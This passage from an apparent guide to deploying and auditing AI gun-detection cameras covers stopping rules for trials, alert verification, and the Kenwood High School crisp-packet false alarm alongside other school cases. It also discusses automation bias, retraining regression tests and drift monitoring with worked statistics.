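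The operator should write down the stopping rules before anyone sees the results, because by the end of a trial the organisation has spent money and staff may have come to like the system. Five of the six SNCF video operators who answered an internal survey wanted to continue, although the software had led to few interventions. Their opinion is evidence of how easy the system is to work with, but it doesn't measure recall or precision.

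For the imaginary station, the rules might look like this:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Send live alerts from a camera | At least 25 of 30 staged fights detected and no more than five false alarms a day, on footage not used to set the threshold |
| Switch a camera's alerts off and investigate | 12 or more false alarms in one day, or a zone that no longer matches the scene |
| Drop a function | Two failed tests in the same season, with a corrected setup for the second |
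| End the trial | No camera meets the first rule after all four seasons, or staff cannot respond in time to be useful |

If a camera averages five false alarms a day and they occur independently, it will reach 12 in a day only about once in 180 days. Real false alarms come in bursts, for instance when a flag flaps all afternoon, so the camera will reach 12 more often than that. This is acceptable because a burst is a good reason to check the camera.

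The person on duty must be able to apply the second rule without waiting for the vendor. SNCF's video operators could switch off cameras that kept sending false alerts only when a representative of the interior ministry was present, and they asked for the power to do it themselves. When a camera's alerts are off, the control room should show this clearly and go back to monitoring that camera in the ordinary way, so that nobody mistakes the lack of alerts for a quiet platform.

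## Verifying an alert and investigating a wrong one

A live alert usually passes through several people before anyone acts on it, and each of them can correct the software's mistake or add a new one. Both happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, when gun-detection software flagged a student holding a bag of crisps. Officials cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came.

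### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends for a lift home after football practice. The school's cameras ran Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert that looks for objects resembling firearms. Omnilert's monitoring staff review each alert above a set threshold before sending it to the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) is the source for most of the times below. The dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

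| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to school and police staff |
| 7.05–7.06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the original alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers, according to the lawsuit |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

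The district says the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That wording omits that the report began with a software alert, which three people had already rejected. In the students' account, summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the boys. The officers handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon.

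CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the cancellation after the search. The district, the company and the students' lawyers all put it within about two minutes of the alert, so the earlier time is much better supported. An investigator should still take the order of events from the system's logs, because the order is easily misreported when an incident happens fast.

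Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its investigation in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general concluded that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

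The four students sued on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which is helping to represent them, lists the company, the county, the school board and individual officials as defendants. The complaint alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether the alert was still active. It also alleges that Omnilert was negligent and that the police stopped and searched the boys unlawfully. The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using such software until it has adequate rules for verifying and cancelling alerts. No court has ruled on these claims.

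One of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News that the principal had overridden the cancellation (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*), but in the inspector general's account she hadn't noticed it. The district would need a rule about who has authority if she overrode the cancellation, but a cancellation that people can't miss if she overlooked it.

### What the software, the reviewer and the procedure each got wrong

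The software misclassified a bag of crisps as a gun, with 90% confidence according to the complaint. The inspector general attributed the alert to the student's hand movement, including its position and angle. Investigators described an item that extended slightly beyond his fingers, near hip or pocket level. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it had all contributed. Matthews reports that the inspector general's findings also mention the object's reflective properties, so the two explanations overlap. Allen said he had "two hands and one finger out", according to The Independent's *Cops swarm and handcuff a student*.

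Omnilert's monitoring team then reviewed an image and wrongly forwarded it because the object closely resembled a gun. The company says that most people would still think it did, but its privacy policy prevents it from releasing the image. Allen, who was shown the image by police, says the object looked like a bag of crisps. The three officials who cancelled the alert came to the same view within two minutes. They had also received a short video, and a few seconds of someone eating may have convinced them.

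Finally, the procedure let a cancelled alert set off a police response. The district says it sent alerts to principals only for awareness and expected them to contact the central safety office with any concerns. But its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol and later corrected this, which suggests the rule wasn't well known. Officials told the inspector general that administrators had been trained in person but couldn't produce attendance records. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a further finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

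Correcting any one of these errors would have kept the police away. It is best to fix the procedure first, because reliably cancelling false alerts would also protect a student holding an umbrella or a phone, while better training on crisp packets may help only with those.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and having staff train with the police twice a year. The Lawyers' Committee also wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. This would work even if a principal missed a text message. A simpler addition would be to print "CANCELLED" across the picture, so that any later screenshot would show the word.

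Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety told the Banner that the district had seen no false positives. He also described calling parents after students were flagged with toy weapons, so he presumably counts those alerts as correct. The district is much smaller and uses a different definition of a false positive, so its record doesn't show that its procedure is better, but alerting fewer people does mean that fewer can miss a cancellation.

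The inspector general found no bias in the alert, reasoning that the software analyses objects, not race or gender. Allen's grandfather disputes the finding. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't ensure equal error rates, because skin tone and lighting affect how clearly a hand stands out from the object it holds. To test for a difference, an auditor would have to film people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same places, and compare the false alarms.

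### A clarinet, a school binder and a gun out of view

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, ZeroEyes software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun, and the school went into lockdown. ZeroEyes analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or police. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check apparently failed. The principal's letter asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the way the student held the clarinet mattered. If so, the software and the analyst may both have relied on posture, the same proxy the inspector general identified at Kenwood.

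Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a detector that gives reviewers no picture. Wi-AI, made by CurvePoint, looks for signs of concealed weapons in the way people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the detector kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the result was nowhere near that. CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges".

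Even 95% could have been too low a target. If 1,500 unarmed students arrive each morning and the system correctly clears 95% of them, it still flags 75. Without a picture, staff can check these alerts only by searching bags or sending students through another detector. The trial exposed the problem before anyone relied on the alerts, and the school switched Wi-AI off, kept its walk-through scanners and will get its money back.

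On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's software was running but raised no alert for his gun. Omnilert says in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the gun was not visible to any camera running the detection software. The company has since advised schools to enable detection on all eligible cameras where feasible.

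If that account is right, the system missed the gun because of a gap in coverage, and retraining the model would not have prevented it. An investigator can check by collecting the recordings from every camera on the gunman's route and looking for frames that show the gun. If a camera without the software recorded it, the remedy is to extend the software to that camera. If a camera with the software recorded it, the account is wrong and the model failed to detect the gun. If no camera recorded it, the school needs another kind of protection.

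A wounded student sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026. According to Matthews, the lawsuit alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit its product. Futurism reports that the suit quotes marketing claims of "unparalleled reliability" and of detecting weapons before a shot is fired. Omnilert's chief executive has said that this was not a case of the software failing to recognise a gun. Both positions could be true, since a product can work within its limits while its buyers misunderstand those limits.

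| Place | First failure | Part played by people | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Crisps scored as a gun | One reviewer passed it, three officials cancelled it, the principal revived it | Make cancellations reach everyone, including dispatchers |
| Lawton Chiles | Clarinet scored as a gun | The reviewer apparently passed it | Review video, with the whole person in view |
| Hempfield | Harmless objects flagged | The school ended the test | Keep it off until it passes a new trial |
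| Antioch | Gun reportedly out of view | No alert to review | Extend coverage or use another safeguard |

### How well people correct a machine

Vendors often answer concerns about false alarms by pointing to human review. Human review worked at Kenwood on the second attempt and apparently failed in Oviedo. Experiments in other fields help explain why it is unreliable.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When the aid gave a recommendation that accurate instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

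Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced. A gun alert labelled "90%" is also a suggestion, and a person who reviews it for a few seconds has less evidence to judge it by than a radiologist with a scan.

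Drawing a box around the suspected object has a similar drawback. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked people's eyes as they looked for targets in images. People searched less of the image when the computer's marks were on the screen, and they were more likely to miss targets it had left unmarked. In a gun alert, a box around the hand could draw attention away from evidence of a false alarm, such as three friends who are also eating crisps.

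Frequent false alarms push reviewers towards trusting the software too little. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine. Rare targets are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer of gun alerts may therefore trust the software too much when the picture is convincing, but too little when it is blurred and hundreds of earlier alerts have turned out to be umbrellas.

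None of these experiments involved gun alerts, so their percentages won't apply to them. An operator can measure its own reviewers' error rates by mixing old clips into their queue. Suppose it adds 40 in a month, half showing staged guns and half past false alarms. If a team passes 19 of the 20 gun clips and six of the 20 false alarms, it misses about 5% of guns and passes 30% of false alarms. The software must hold back these test alerts after the reviewer's decision so that none reach the police.

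A second reviewer helps most when they work independently of the first. If each wrongly passes 10% of false alerts and their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass only 1%. If both look at the same misleading frame with the same box drawn on it, they may pass nearly the same alerts, which would keep the figure close to 10%. The second reviewer should therefore watch the video and write down what the person is holding before seeing the score or the first reviewer's verdict.

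A second review takes time. Vendors claim to go from capturing an image to sending officers in under five seconds, according to Undark, and the Antioch shooting was over within 17 seconds. But David Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, said in remarks quoted by Futurism that he had never seen one "where there was a lack of notification". Once someone fires, people call for help. The extra minute matters most when a camera records the gun well before the first shot. A school could cover that case by telling its own security staff at once and asking the police to come only after the second review, unless someone hears a shot or reports a threat.

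### What the vendors say and which figures exist

After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert said that its system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. In November 2026 it told WMAR-2 News that it was sorry for the students' fear. It said that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The risk of missing a gun is a reasonable defence of a low threshold, but sending every possible firearm for review makes the product's safety depend on a procedure that belongs partly to the customer.

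The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes an older claim by Omnilert that its software reduces false positives by distinguishing guns from objects such as phones and hand tools. The same article says that 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County were false positives, which the inspector general's figures, as Matthews explains them, don't quite support. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police.

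If both figures applied to the same 10,000 flagged objects, 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would lead to a call to the police. Some of the other 396 or so would show replica weapons or objects worth a closer look, so they wouldn't all be software errors. A buyer can use the figures to plan staffing, but they don't give the software's precision for real guns or any information about guns it missed.

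One of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. With 7,000 cameras and 165 schools, that would be about one per camera every 19 months, but one per school every two weeks. Buyers should therefore ask for the total across all their cameras as well as the rate per camera. The AI Incident Database lists another reported false alert from the same system, which led staff to move students at Parkville High in November 2025.

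ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Calculating precision and recall would also require the number of false alarms and missed guns. Jacobs notes that the company has released little data on accuracy or false alarms, and that the Florida district, which pays $250,000 for the service, declined to say whether the service had ever stopped a real threat. The company also says its analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, the "black screen" mode described in the first section.

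Walk-through scanners in schools have the same gap between claims and evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission accused one maker, Evolv, of misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to let schools leave their contracts. In *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, Blad (2026) reports that five of the 65 affected districts asked to leave. She also reports that an AI detector in Nashville found a loaded handgun in a student's backpack in March 2026. But no federal agency tracks the use of these systems, so nobody can compare such finds with the misses and false alarms nationwide.

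Criminologist Beidi Dong told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real schools. Schools could help answer this by publishing logs of every alert, its outcome and any weapon found by other means.

### Finding the cause of a wrong alert

The first job after a wrong alert is to save the evidence before the system deletes it. The investigator needs the original video from a minute before the alert to a minute after, the model version, the threshold, and the score and OOD score for every frame. The investigator also needs a record of who opened which message and when. Running the saved video through the same model version should reproduce the score. If it doesn't, something else has changed, such as the video compression, and the investigator needs to find that change before going further.

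The OOD score then helps to locate the fault. If it was above its threshold, the system rated the scene as unfamiliar but sent an ordinary alert anyway, so the fault lies in how the system uses the score. If it was below, either the score failed to detect something new or the clip resembled real examples of guns in the training footage. The nearest training clips can help to distinguish these two cases. If they show people holding pistols at hip level, the bag was probably an ambiguous case. If they show dark car parks, the model may have reacted to the light. The published accounts of Kenwood give no OOD score, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right there.

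Next, the investigator restages the scene and changes one thing at a time. Adults should play the parts, with the alerts disconnected and the police informed. The results below are invented, and each row covers ten takes.

| Object | Hand position | Light | Takes that raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp packet | At the hip, angled | Evening lamps | 9 |
| Crisp packet | At the hip, angled | Daylight | 8 |
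| Phone | At the hip, angled | Evening lamps | 7 |
| Crisp packet | In front of the chest | Evening lamps | 1 |

Here the hand position explains most of the alerts. The differences between nine, eight and seven are too small to distinguish from chance. A test like this could show whether the inspector general or the company explained the Kenwood alert better.

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. Foil, for example, might matter only under lamps that make it glint. Two objects, two hand positions and two kinds of light give eight combinations, or 80 takes at ten each, which a small team could film in an evening and an afternoon. Editing the saved video is quicker, but painting out a packet creates an image that may be unlike anything in the training footage.

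The investigator then records a cause for each stage that failed, along with the person responsible for fixing it. The cause should be specific enough to show what to change, such as "the cancellation arrived as a separate text message, which the enlarged picture hid" rather than "human error". The same form should cover misses, with "no camera had a view" as one possible cause.

### Retraining and testing on old cases

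The saved clip and its restaged versions belong in a permanent test set that the developer never uses for training. For training, the developer can film other people with other objects in the same posture. Half of these clips should show realistic replica guns, because if every new clip of a hand at the hip is harmless, the model may learn to ignore guns there.

Retraining can fix one error and cause another, so the new version has to pass the old cases too. Suppose the test set has 40 harmless objects that look like guns and 60 staged guns. The old version raises false alarms on 12 of the harmless objects and detects 54 of the guns. The new version raises only 3 false alarms but detects 47 guns, because it misses 9 that the old version detected and detects 2 that the old version missed.

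The two versions disagree on 11 guns. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance that the new version would lose at least nine is

(55 + 11 + 1) / 2^11 = 67 / 2,048 = 3.3%

The drop is therefore probably real, and the developer should not release this version as it stands. Part of the cause may be that the new version gives lower scores in general, which a lower threshold would correct. The developer can check this by choosing thresholds at which both versions detect the same number of guns in a separate set of validation clips, then comparing their false alarms on those clips.

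After several rounds of retraining, developers will have made many choices that suit the permanent test set, even if they never trained the model on its clips. They should therefore test the current model on each new incident before adding it to the set. If successive versions pass every old case but fail on each new one, the retraining is fixing errors on individual objects without improving the model in general.

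### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the live footage after installation. The simplest sign is a change in the number of alerts. Suppose a camera averages 14 alerts a week and then sends 27 in one week. If alerts arrive independently, a count that high would occur about once in 760 weeks, so someone should check the camera. With 20 such cameras, chance alone would produce a false warning about every nine months. Several alerts about one incident should count as one, or a single busy evening will look like drift.

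A week without alerts deserves as much attention. If a camera averages 14 alerts a week, a week with none would occur by chance about once in 1.2 million weeks, so the camera has probably lost its picture or the software has stopped. Gun detectors like Baltimore County's produce too few forwarded alerts for this check to work camera by camera. The operator can instead count the objects the software flags before anyone filters them. If 4% get through, that count would be about 25 times as large.

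Some changes affect the footage before they affect the alerts. To find these, the operator can compare the features of recent clips with those from the trial, one feature at a time, or compare a summary such as the OOD score. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the share of clips at or below each score, F(s), and takes the largest gap between the two samples:

D = max over s of |F_trial(s) − F_now(s)|

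With n clips in one sample and m in the other, the gap is significant at the 1% level if it exceeds about 1.63 × √((n + m)/(nm)). For 200 clips each, the limit is 0.163. These are invented counts for one camera:

| OOD score at or below | Trial clips | Recent clips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 (15%) | 18 (9%) | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 110 (55%) | 74 (37%) | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 170 (85%) | 144 (72%) | 0.13 |
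| 0.8 | 194 (97%) | 186 (93%) | 0.04 |

The gap of 0.18 is above the limit, so the recent clips are less familiar to the model than those from the trial. Both sets of clips must come from random moments at matching hours and weekdays, not from a single rainy hour. With 20 cameras and a weekly test, a warning would occur by chance about once every five weeks. With samples as large as 20,000 clips each, a gap of 0.02 is statistically significant even if it has no effect on the alerts, so the operator should also set a minimum gap, such as 0.10.

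As with the supermarket's hand-held scanners, the test can't detect a change in what a familiar movement means, such as when a drama group starts rehearsing with replica pistols. Staff can find such a change by recording the outcome of each alert, or they can tell the operator about the rehearsals.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Alerts from a camera stop, or exceed the weekly limit | Check the picture, zones and software the same day |
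| Feature gap is above both limits | Label recent clips and repeat a short staged test; pause the camera's alerts if it fails the limits set for the trial |
| A new version fails cases that the old one passed | Keep the old version running |
| A false alert leads to a police response | Stop forwarding to police without a phone call between named people until the investigation has fixed the procedure |

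The last response leaves the detector on, because switching it off would also remove any chance of it detecting a real gun. A phone call adds perhaps a minute and lets the dispatcher ask the caller whether the alert is still active. Before normal forwarding resumes, staff should rehearse the full sequence with a test alert that one person cancels and another then tries to report. The rehearsal succeeds only if the dispatcher finds the cancellation and sends nobody.
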